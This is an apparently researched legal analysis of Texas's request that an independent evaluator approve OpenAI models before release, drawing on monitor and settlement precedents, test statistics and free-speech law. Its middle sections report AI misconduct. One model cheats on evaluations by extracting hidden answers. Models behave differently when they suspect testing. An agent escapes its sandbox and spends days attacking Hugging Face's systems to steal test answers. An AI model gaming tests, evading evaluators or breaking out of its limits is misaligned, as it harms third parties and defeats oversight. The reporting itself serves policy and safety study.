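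A judge could avoid some of this by listing the changes that need approval. The order might cover any model that replaces the default one in ChatGPT, and any tool that lets ChatGPT spend money or contact other people. It could allow smaller changes without approval if the product did no worse than before on a fixed set of safety tests. OpenAI would at least know what to submit, but the judge would be designing a regulatory system that no Texas statute describes.

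### Which failures would count

Texas wants the evaluator to review "safety guardrails" but doesn't list the dangers they should guard against. The petition is mostly about suicide, eating disorders, violence, drugs and emotional dependence. The evaluators with the deepest access to frontier developers mostly study other dangers. METR measures how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers. Neither kind of test measures whether a model helps a 15-year-old hide an eating disorder.

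The dangers described in the petition are also harder to define. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is reproducible, clearly undesirable to nearly everyone, and fixable by a specific technical change. Behavioural flaws include conduct that harms users' wellbeing or makes a system less trustworthy, and most of the conduct in the petition belongs in this group. If a user asks for a diet of 800 calories a day, a good answer depends on whether she has a doctor supervising her or an eating disorder, and ChatGPT may not be able to tell.

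The clause, as quoted, also doesn't require evaluators to check that a model is still useful. A model that refused to discuss medicine, sadness or food would pass almost any test for harmful answers, but it would be little use to a nurse and might turn away a suicidal person who needed a crisis line. A sensible evaluator would therefore count unnecessary refusals as failures.

### The pass mark, the cost and the right of appeal

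METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
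|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors, relying partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend. Researchers can reasonably form a judgment this way, but it would be a poor basis for a legal decision, because an evaluator who had to pass or fail the model could reach either result by choosing a scoring rule.

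A fixed pass mark could also leave Texans with a worse product. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 answered acceptably in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the version it replaced. With a pass mark of 95%, the evaluator would have had to refuse the update, and Texans would have kept the version that scored 77%. Requiring each model to be at least as safe as the one it replaces would avoid this, but it would also allow the release of a bad model whose predecessor was worse.

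The clause doesn't specify who would pay. METR and Transluce take no fees from the companies for their current assessments, though the companies supply computing power. Donors may be less willing to fund a review that a court has ordered for OpenAI's benefit or punishment. If OpenAI paid the evaluator directly, the evaluator would have a financial reason to please the company. The judge could reduce that risk by fixing the fee in advance and making it payable whatever the decision.

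Without a deadline, an evaluator could block a model by not finishing its review. A judge could give the evaluator a deadline, such as 60 days, and let OpenAI release the model if the evaluator had not refused approval in writing by then.

An appeal against the evaluator's refusal to approve a model would probably go first to the trial judge, who keeps jurisdiction over the injunction, and then to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals. If the judge deferred to the evaluator, a private organisation would have nearly final authority over what software Texans may use. If the judge instead reviewed each refusal from scratch, a state district court would be deciding whether a frontier model had been adequately tested. The state might also want to appeal if the evaluator approved a model that the attorney general thought unsafe. Court-ordered monitors in other kinds of case usually report to a judge on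 whether a company is obeying an order, which leads to fewer disputes of this sort.

### Who evaluates frontier models now

Governments and nonprofits already examine models before release, by agreement with the developers. Federal review remains voluntary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it had a different name. In 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day.

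The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models from the leading developers and can't block a release. It tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that happened under the Texas clause, it would be hard to know what the evaluator had approved.

METR's access at Anthropic is the closest. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving them access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't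 veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of confidential information.

Those removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions, but a court would need more than that to decide an appeal. OpenAI would probably have to hand over trade secrets and ask the judge to seal them, although Texas rules presume that court records are open.

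OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026, less than four weeks after Texas sued. The terms differ for each group.

| Group | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
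| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who come in, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce writes that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Altman had promised that level of access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo secured the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

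None of these evaluators can stop a release. Their influence comes from what they tell the company and what they publish. Transluce can take a complaint as far as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. OpenAI has said since 2024 that this committee can delay a release over safety concerns. A judge who wanted a check on releases without creating a new licensing body could order OpenAI to give the committee an outside report on each major model. Texas would probably find that too weak, because the committee belongs to the defendant.

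METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI did not use that right to change any conclusion, but METR wrote that the public should not mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

### How many test conversations a pass would need

An evaluator can show that a model's harmful answers are probably rarer than some limit, but can't prove that the model never gives one. The number of tests needed depends on the limit.

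Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of every 10,000. The chance that it gets through *n* conversations without a failure is 0.9999 to the power *n*. That chance is about 37% after 10,000 conversations, so seeing no failures would be only weak evidence of a lower failure rate. It falls to 5% after about 30,000. An evaluator who sees no failure in 30,000 conversations can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

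Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: divide three by the failure rate to get the number of clean tests required.

| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A single failure raises the requirement for the middle row to about 47,000. Someone also has to judge every answer. At five minutes per conversation, 30,000 conversations would take one person 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work. A second AI model could grade them much faster, but it makes mistakes. If it missed half of the harmful answers, the evaluator would need 60,000 clean conversations to support the same conclusion.

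Texas might not be satisfied even if a model answered only 1 in 10,000 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent harmfully. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain such signs. If Texans sent ten million messages a day, an invented figure, about 5,000 would contain them, and the model would answer one harmfully every two days, or about 180 times a year. A judge would have to decide whether the model was safe enough to approve.

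The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Thirty thousand versions of the same blunt question about suicide would show how ChatGPT handles that question, but little about how it responds to a teenager who mentions suicide indirectly after weeks of talking about school. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which are the slowest and most expensive kind to test. Monitoring after release uses real conversations, and far more of them than any evaluator could test, but failures are found only after a user has received the answer.

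### When a model suspects a test

Models sometimes detect signs of testing. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, and Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

METR's observation doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better because it suspected a test. But a pass is useful only if the model acts the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it, and the evaluator may have few such cases to check.

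Suppose an evaluator ran 30,000 conversations without a failure, and the model suspected a test in 96% of them. Only the other 1,200 would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the rule of three, those 1,200 support a failure rate below 1 in 400, a bound 25 times weaker than the 1 in 10,000 that the full 30,000 would suggest. The evidence could be weaker still, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in the reasoning that evaluators read. It could also be stronger, because an ordinary question about dieting may give a model little reason to suspect a test.

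Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, for instance by using real conversations with the names removed. They can also examine a model's internal workings for signs that it recognises a test. Both methods require the company's help, and the second is still being researched. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also detect worse conduct. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. An approval rule would worsen this problem, because OpenAI would have a strong commercial reason to train models to do well on the evaluator's tests.

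### Review times and OpenAI's releases

OpenAI releases models faster than some of its evaluators finish their work. Its 2026 releases included GPT-5.3-Codex in early February, GPT-5.5 in late April, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which OpenAI reports its safety tests, is dated July 9, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

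The table shows when each model would have become available in Texas if the evaluator had started on the release date and taken as long as Transluce's pilot, METR's work at Anthropic or Apollo's pilot.

| Model | Released elsewhere | Texas after 6 weeks | Texas after 11 weeks | Texas after 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early February | Mid-March | Late April | Early June |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April | Early June | Early July | Late August |
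| GPT-5.6 Sol | Early July | Late August | Late September | Early November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Late December | Early February 2027 | Mid-March 2027 |

With a four-month review, Texans would have received GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 after the rest of the country already had a newer model. A narrower review could be quicker, because the evaluators' projects in this comparison examine much more than one model's guardrails.

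The evaluator could also start before the model was finished. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Early testing saves time, but if the company then changed the model, the evaluator would have to check the final version too. OpenAI could further shorten Texas's delay relative to other places by slowing its releases everywhere. Texas might count that as a success. A state court would then have set the pace of releases for a product used around the world.

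For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whole companies, including their best internal models and how they monitored them, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals not tied to model releases. A twice-yearly review of OpenAI would fit the release calendar more easily than an approval for each model. It would also give the court information about unreleased models.

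### Dangers before release

Some of the dangers that concern Texas arise before OpenAI releases a model. On August 3, 2026, Paxton and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman about a July incident. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), relies on press reports and an account by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

According to the letter, OpenAI was testing how well an AI agent could attack computer systems. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it exploited a software flaw to get online. It then spent several days breaking into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test, taking more than 17,000 hostile actions. OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

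The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop such tests until it could run them safely. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

The approval rule would not have prevented any of this. One of the models was unreleased, so OpenAI had nothing to submit. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyberattacks, to measure what the agent could do without them. An evaluator could have correctly approved those filters for public use.

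Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, and that evaluators need an employee's access throughout development. Apollo wants such access itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. METR's tests did give a warning in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of its tasks to find hidden answers. But the escape also depended on a flaw in OpenAI's test environment and on nobody noticing for days. An evaluator given only the model could not have found either weakness.

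A release rule might slightly increase the risk. While a model waited for approval, OpenAI's staff could keep using and testing it internally, and the company would have no ChatGPT revenue from Texas to lose if it skipped precautions in this internal work. Accounts of the October petition mention no request to restrict internal tests, although Paxton had demanded such restrictions in August. An order restricting internal tests would be harder to base on the DTPA than the approval rule, because OpenAI makes no sales or statements to Texans when it runs experiments on its own computers.

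## Outside reviewers inside companies: orders and settlements

American courts have often placed outsiders in large companies, and some of them have tested software before its release. OpenAI's evaluator would also have the power to block a product. Whether the company consented also matters, because a judge can approve settlement terms that would be hard to impose after a trial.

### Monitors at Apple and Google

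In July 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in Manhattan, found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. She then appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor Apple for two years. Bromwich could interview staff, read relevant documents and recommend changes to Apple's antitrust policies and training, but he had no power over Apple's products.

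Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview senior executives, and asked the court to remove him. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, refused to suspend his work in 2014. But it interpreted his role narrowly, saying he could check whether Apple had proper policies and training but could not look for new violations. In 2015 it upheld Cote's refusal to remove him.

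Google has a more powerful overseer, a five-member technical committee. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) created it to help enforce the remedies ordered after Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search. Texas is one of the plaintiffs, so the attorney general's office knows this arrangement.

The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Members can't work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards. If a Texas judge copied that rule, METR would probably have to stop its work at Anthropic before it could evaluate OpenAI.

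The committee can interview any Google employee, inspect documents and study source code, all at Google's expense. If it suspects a breach, it must tell the plaintiffs immediately. It can't punish Google or stop a product, and Google can challenge its recommendations in court. Mehta called it an "instrument" for helping the Justice Department, according to Courthouse News.

One term of the judgment does require advance approval, but from the plaintiffs and for a tool that the court ordered Google to build as part of the remedy. The tool is for sharing search data with rivals, and it counts as finished only when the plaintiffs, after consulting the committee, decide that it and its privacy safeguards work.

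Mehta also refused several of the plaintiffs' requests. He rejected bans on retaliation and circumvention as too vague for Federal Rule 65(d), the counterpart of Texas Rule 683 (opinion extracted in Picker's *Antitrust*, 2025).

The committee's first three members took office in January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has told Mehta that the enforcers want measures that go beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

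### The monitor that New Mexico wanted at Meta

A ruling against Meta in August 2026 bears more directly on the Texas request. After a jury set penalties in New Mexico's child safety case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial without a jury and found that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community's health or safety. He ordered Meta to change its products and pay $567 million for prevention and treatment, but refused to appoint the Child Safety Monitor that the state wanted.

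The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) compares Meta to a polluting factory. A monitor would normally measure known pollutants against set limits. The monitor New Mexico proposed would also have chosen which pollutants to test for, decided how much of each was acceptable and considered whether the factory should make something else. Judge Biedscheid called the state's proposed standards "extremely vague and, often, aspirational".

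OpenAI could use this reasoning almost unchanged. The Texas clause would likewise leave the evaluator to choose the dangers and the pass mark.

Biedscheid also had wider powers than the DTPA gives a Texas judge. Public nuisance law let him fit the remedy to the circumstances, while section 17.47 refers to restraining and preventing violations. Texas can respond that he objected to the monitor's vague task and never ruled that he lacked the power to appoint one. He said he might appoint a monitor or special master later if a particular requirement kept causing disputes. A Texas clause that specified the dangers and limits would address much of his objection.

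His other rulings show which changes to a product a judge may be willing to order:

| Measure at Meta | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to recommendation algorithms | Refused | Vague, intrusive and likely to conflict with federal law |
| Limits on autoplay and endless scrolling | Refused | Competitors would keep these features, and limits could affect speech |
| Proof of identity for the youngest users | Refused | Unworkable, and users would move to other platforms |
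| No notifications to minors at night or in school hours, with exceptions | Ordered | Notifications have little to do with content |
| No romantic or sexual chatbot conversations with minors | Ordered | Meta should have expected such misuse |

Biedscheid worried repeatedly about regulating one company at a time. He wrote that features used across the industry were a matter for legislators or the executive, and that restricting Meta alone could unreasonably harm it. OpenAI's spokesperson made much the same complaint about the Texas suit.

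The order does give the state some power of approval. Meta must show minors a safety banner at least once a week, and New Mexico can edit the banner, which requires the state's approval. For five years, Meta can't remove or weaken the required protections unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it. A Texas judge could adapt that term by forbidding OpenAI to release a model in Texas without specified protections for teenagers. OpenAI could then release any model with those protections without waiting for an evaluator.

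Meta must report on its compliance twice a year, and New Mexico can ask outside experts to check. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that the company would appeal. A Meta compliance executive testified at the trial that a monitor would slow the development of safety features, according to Salvatore's *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (2026). The judge did not mention that testimony in the stated reasons for refusing the monitor.

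### Microsoft before and after it settled

Microsoft got one court-appointed outsider removed and later accepted several. In 1997 a federal judge asked Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to examine whether the company had broken an earlier settlement by bundling its web browser with Windows. Microsoft objected, and the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled the appointment in 1998 because the judge had referred the central question in the dispute to him.

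Microsoft then settled a larger antitrust case with the Justice Department and several states. The settlement, which a judge approved in 2002, created a three-member technical committee with access to the company's staff and source code. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee built tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before their release.

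This is the best precedent for outside experts examining unreleased software. But the committee checked whether Microsoft had kept specific promises about competition, such as letting other companies' programs work with Windows. It could report a problem to the enforcers but couldn't block either product. To act on a report, the enforcers had to go to the judge, and the settlement barred them from using the committee's findings as evidence.

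According to Arnao and colleagues, Microsoft expected to spend nine months documenting the technology that its rivals needed, but the job took years. Microsoft's project staff grew from 10 to 800, and the committee and its staff reached 40 people. An evaluator of ChatGPT would face a product that changes much faster than Windows did.

### Assessors at Facebook and an auditor for Pieces

The Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring a company to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy or security programme every two years. These orders usually last 20 years. The assessor reports on the programme but doesn't decide what the company may sell.

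Facebook's experience shows how little such a report can reveal. The company accepted an outside assessor in a 2012 order and hired the accounting firm PwC. PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. Facebook learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, but the assessment didn't reveal this.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. The FTC must now approve the assessor, and Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launching it. Facebook does these reviews itself and makes the final decision, while the assessor examines whether the process works. If OpenAI accepted similar terms, it would have to document the risks of each model before release, and Texas would get an independent check on OpenAI's methods.

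The FTC has had less success when a company fought. The order that LabMD defeated on appeal also required regular outside assessments.

Texas has already used an outside auditor in a settlement about AI. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning its summaries almost never contained serious fabrications. Paxton's office alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty.

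For five years, Pieces must explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure in its advertising. It can instead hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance, but it must then keep its advertising consistent with the results. By the rule of three, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support the advertised figure with 95% confidence.

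Pieces can choose whether to explain its figures or have an auditor test them, and the auditor can't take the software away from hospitals. The remedy therefore fits a law against deception well. Texas could seek the same remedy against OpenAI, requiring the company to explain any figure it advertises for how rarely ChatGPT gives dangerous answers, or let an outsider test it.

Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a type of settlement under section 17.58 of the DTPA. If the company breaks its terms, the breach itself is enough to establish a violation of the Act unless the company rebuts it with evidence, so Texas would not have to prove the original deception first.

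### OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware

OpenAI has already promised California and Delaware that a committee can block its models. In 2025 the company wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit parent. The two states' attorneys general could have challenged the change in court. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, after OpenAI made a series of commitments.

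Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power.

This is a real veto over products, but the people who hold it are directors of OpenAI's parent organisation. The main safeguard for their independence is that the chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the for-profit company's board. The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions.

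California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries and can also go to court. Texas signed neither agreement and can't enforce either one. California and Delaware can make OpenAI preserve the committee's power, but the terms don't let them order the committee to stop a particular model.

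Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two release delays, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. He also said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that the company hadn't resisted. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

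The coalition Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI properly. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also isn't clear whether anyone told the committee about earlier security failures before hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), though Kolter's later testimony is some evidence against that view.

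Texas can point to the committee as proof that OpenAI can run its business while someone other than its managers has the power to stop a release. OpenAI can argue that the committee makes a second veto unnecessary. Texas's lawyers could then ask during the lawsuit for records of what the committee did about the models named in the petition.

### Special masters and the limits on delegation

Rule 171 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint an outsider as a "master in chancery", usually called a special master, "in exceptional cases, for good cause". A master can collect evidence, question witnesses under oath and report to the judge. The judge may accept, change or reject the report.

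The Texas Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Simpson v. Canales* (1991), a case about exposure to toxic chemicals. The trial judge had sent every dispute over the exchange of evidence to a master. The Supreme Court held that this was an abuse of discretion, since a complicated case or a busy court isn't enough to justify appointing a master. Judging a frontier model requires unusual expertise, so Texas would have a better argument than the one that failed there. But OpenAI could reply that judges routinely decide technical disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

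The petition would make the evaluator's approval a condition of release, but even a validly appointed master can only make recommendations to the judge. To fit Rule 171, the evaluator would have to report on each model and leave the decision to the judge. The rule also requires a master to be a citizen of Texas, which would exclude most of the people who now test frontier models.

Another Texas Supreme Court decision limits the power the state can give to private groups. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the court struck down a law that let a foundation run by cotton growers charge other growers for pest control. The court considered, among other things, whether a public body meaningfully reviewed the foundation's actions, whether the foundation had a financial interest and whether the law gave it adequate standards.

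*Boll Weevil* concerned power granted by the legislature, so it doesn't directly control a judge's order. The same questions would still be awkward for Texas because, although an independent evaluator could be expert and free of financial interests, the clause sets no standards for the evaluator to follow and doesn't mention any review of its decisions.

### How the precedents compare with the Texas request

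| Arrangement | Imposed or agreed | What the reviewer examines | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's monitor | Imposed | Conduct | Advise |
| Google's technical committee | Imposed | Conduct and technical systems | Advise |
| New Mexico's order against Meta | Imposed | Safety notices and protections | The state can veto some changes |
| Microsoft's technical committee | Agreed | Conduct and unreleased products | Advise |
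| Facebook's assessor | Agreed | Conduct | Advise |
| Pieces's optional auditor | Agreed | Product accuracy | Limit advertising claims |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Agreed | Products | Veto, held inside OpenAI |
| Texas's proposed evaluator | Imposed, if the court grants it | Products | Veto |

None of the other orders or settlements forced an unwilling company to let an outsider review and veto whole products. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) describes the request as "independent safety reviews". If Texas wanted only reviews, it could cite Google's committee, which was imposed, and Microsoft's, which the company agreed to. The request goes further than both because it includes the words "approved its release", which would give the outsider a veto.

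Food and drug law has a closer precedent. When a manufacturer repeatedly breaks safety rules, a federal court can order it to stop production until an independent expert certifies its operations and the Food and Drug Administration agrees that it may resume. Companies usually accept these terms, but courts have also imposed them after contested cases. Such an order can keep products off the market, as the approval rule would.

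But those courts enforce detailed federal rules on matters such as contamination and record-keeping, so the expert can compare a factory with the rules. A public agency makes the final decision. No Texas law contains comparable rules for chatbot safety, and the DTPA doesn't give any agency the job of approving models.

### What a settlement could contain

A judge who imposes an order needs legal authority for each part of it, but a company that settles can promise more than the law requires, as it can in any contract. In *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court could approve a settlement with broader remedies than it could have ordered after a trial, provided the terms were lawful and related to the case.

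Consent would also remove some of the Texas obstacles. Under *Simpson*, the strict conditions of Rule 171 don't apply to a master whom both sides accept, and OpenAI could give up objections that might succeed on appeal.

A workable agreement would fill the gaps in the petition's clause, such as what counts as a new model and when a review is due. The evaluator could send its report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and to the attorney general at the same time. The committee could still release a model against the evaluator's advice, but it would have to give Texas its reasons in writing.

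If Texas insisted on a veto, OpenAI could accept a temporary one. For example, the evaluator could hold back a model for 30 days, and the state would then have to persuade a judge to extend the delay. The agreement could also set a payment for each unapproved release, as pollution settlements often do for missed deadlines. That payment could be large enough to matter to OpenAI, unlike the DTPA's $50,000 maximum for violating an injunction.

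A settlement would get Texas protections sooner and avoid the risk of a higher court rejecting the approval rule altogether, but the state would probably have to give up a lot of money. OpenAI would limit its exposure to penalties, avoid a public trial over its internal documents and have some say in choosing the evaluator. Altman would want the state to drop the claims against him personally.

Each side also has reasons to hold out. OpenAI may think it can defeat the approval rule in court, which would give it little reason to accept a permanent version. Any outside reviewer it accepts in Texas could also become the starting point for talks with the other states that have sued. Johnson, who takes over the case in January, may not want his first major agreement with a technology company to leave the final decision with a committee of that company's parent organisation.

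## The free speech objection to pre-release approval

Even if the DTPA authorised the approval rule, the US and Texas constitutions might forbid it. Both protect speech and make it especially hard for a government to impose a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. OpenAI already relies on the First Amendment in a federal lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow has replied that free speech protections don't shield the company from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

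OpenAI's lawyers could build the objection to the approval rule from four premises:

1. ChatGPT's output, or the model that produces it, is speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. An order that forbids OpenAI to release a model until an evaluator approves it is a prior restraint.
3. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid.
4. Texas has no reason strong enough to overcome that presumption.

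If all four are true, a judge must refuse the approval rule even if Texas proves that OpenAI deceived people. The presumption against prior restraints is settled law, but the least settled question is whether a chatbot produces speech.

### Code and models as speech

The main cases on software as speech concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption programs, and it counted posting one online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour, two to one. The majority held that source code, the text programmers write and read, can be protected speech, and that the licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline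 and no proper supervision by a court.

The *Bernstein* ruling has little formal weight, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected, but said that judges must also consider what the code can do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an injunction against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but found that the injunction targeted its effect on DVDs. Texas can cite *Corley* as a case of a court keeping software from the public, although the judges in that case knew exactly which program they were forbidding.

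These cases only weakly support the idea that a model is itself speech. A model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write but not the weights. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues instead that language models are "pure speech" because they model expressive activity.

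This argument also poses a practical difficulty for OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its ChatGPT models secret, whereas Bernstein wanted other people to read his code. OpenAI would do better to rely on ChatGPT's answers, which users do read.

### Chatbot answers as speech

The best-known ruling on chatbot answers is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. In May 2025 she refused. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Courthouse News reported. (LLM stands for large language model.)

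Conway's ruling is narrower than it sounds. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points to her qualifier, "at this stage", which left the question open for later in the case. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case then settled before she could decide the question on the evidence.

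In *Garcia*, the plaintiff cited a 1983 federal appeals court ruling about a talking cat to argue that speech needs a human speaker. The court had rejected a challenge to a business licence by a couple who took money from people who came to hear their cat, Blackie, speak. The judges joked that Blackie could assert any speech rights himself. Character.AI's lawyers called the comparison misplaced, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

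Other rulings have also left the question open. In May 2025 a Georgia state judge rejected a defamation suit against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge applied the constitutional rules that make it hard for public figures to win such suits, but did not decide whether ChatGPT's text was protected. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a judge considering whether to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over Google's AI left the suit's new legal issues undecided. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* concluded that month that courts had given no definitive guidance.

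Scholars disagree about whether speech needs a person who means something by it. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because neither the company nor the user decides what they will contain. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy make a related argument, which they call "speech certainty," that people speak only when they know what they are saying as they say it. OpenAI doesn't know what answer ChatGPT will give a particular user, so under this test the answer is not OpenAI's speech.

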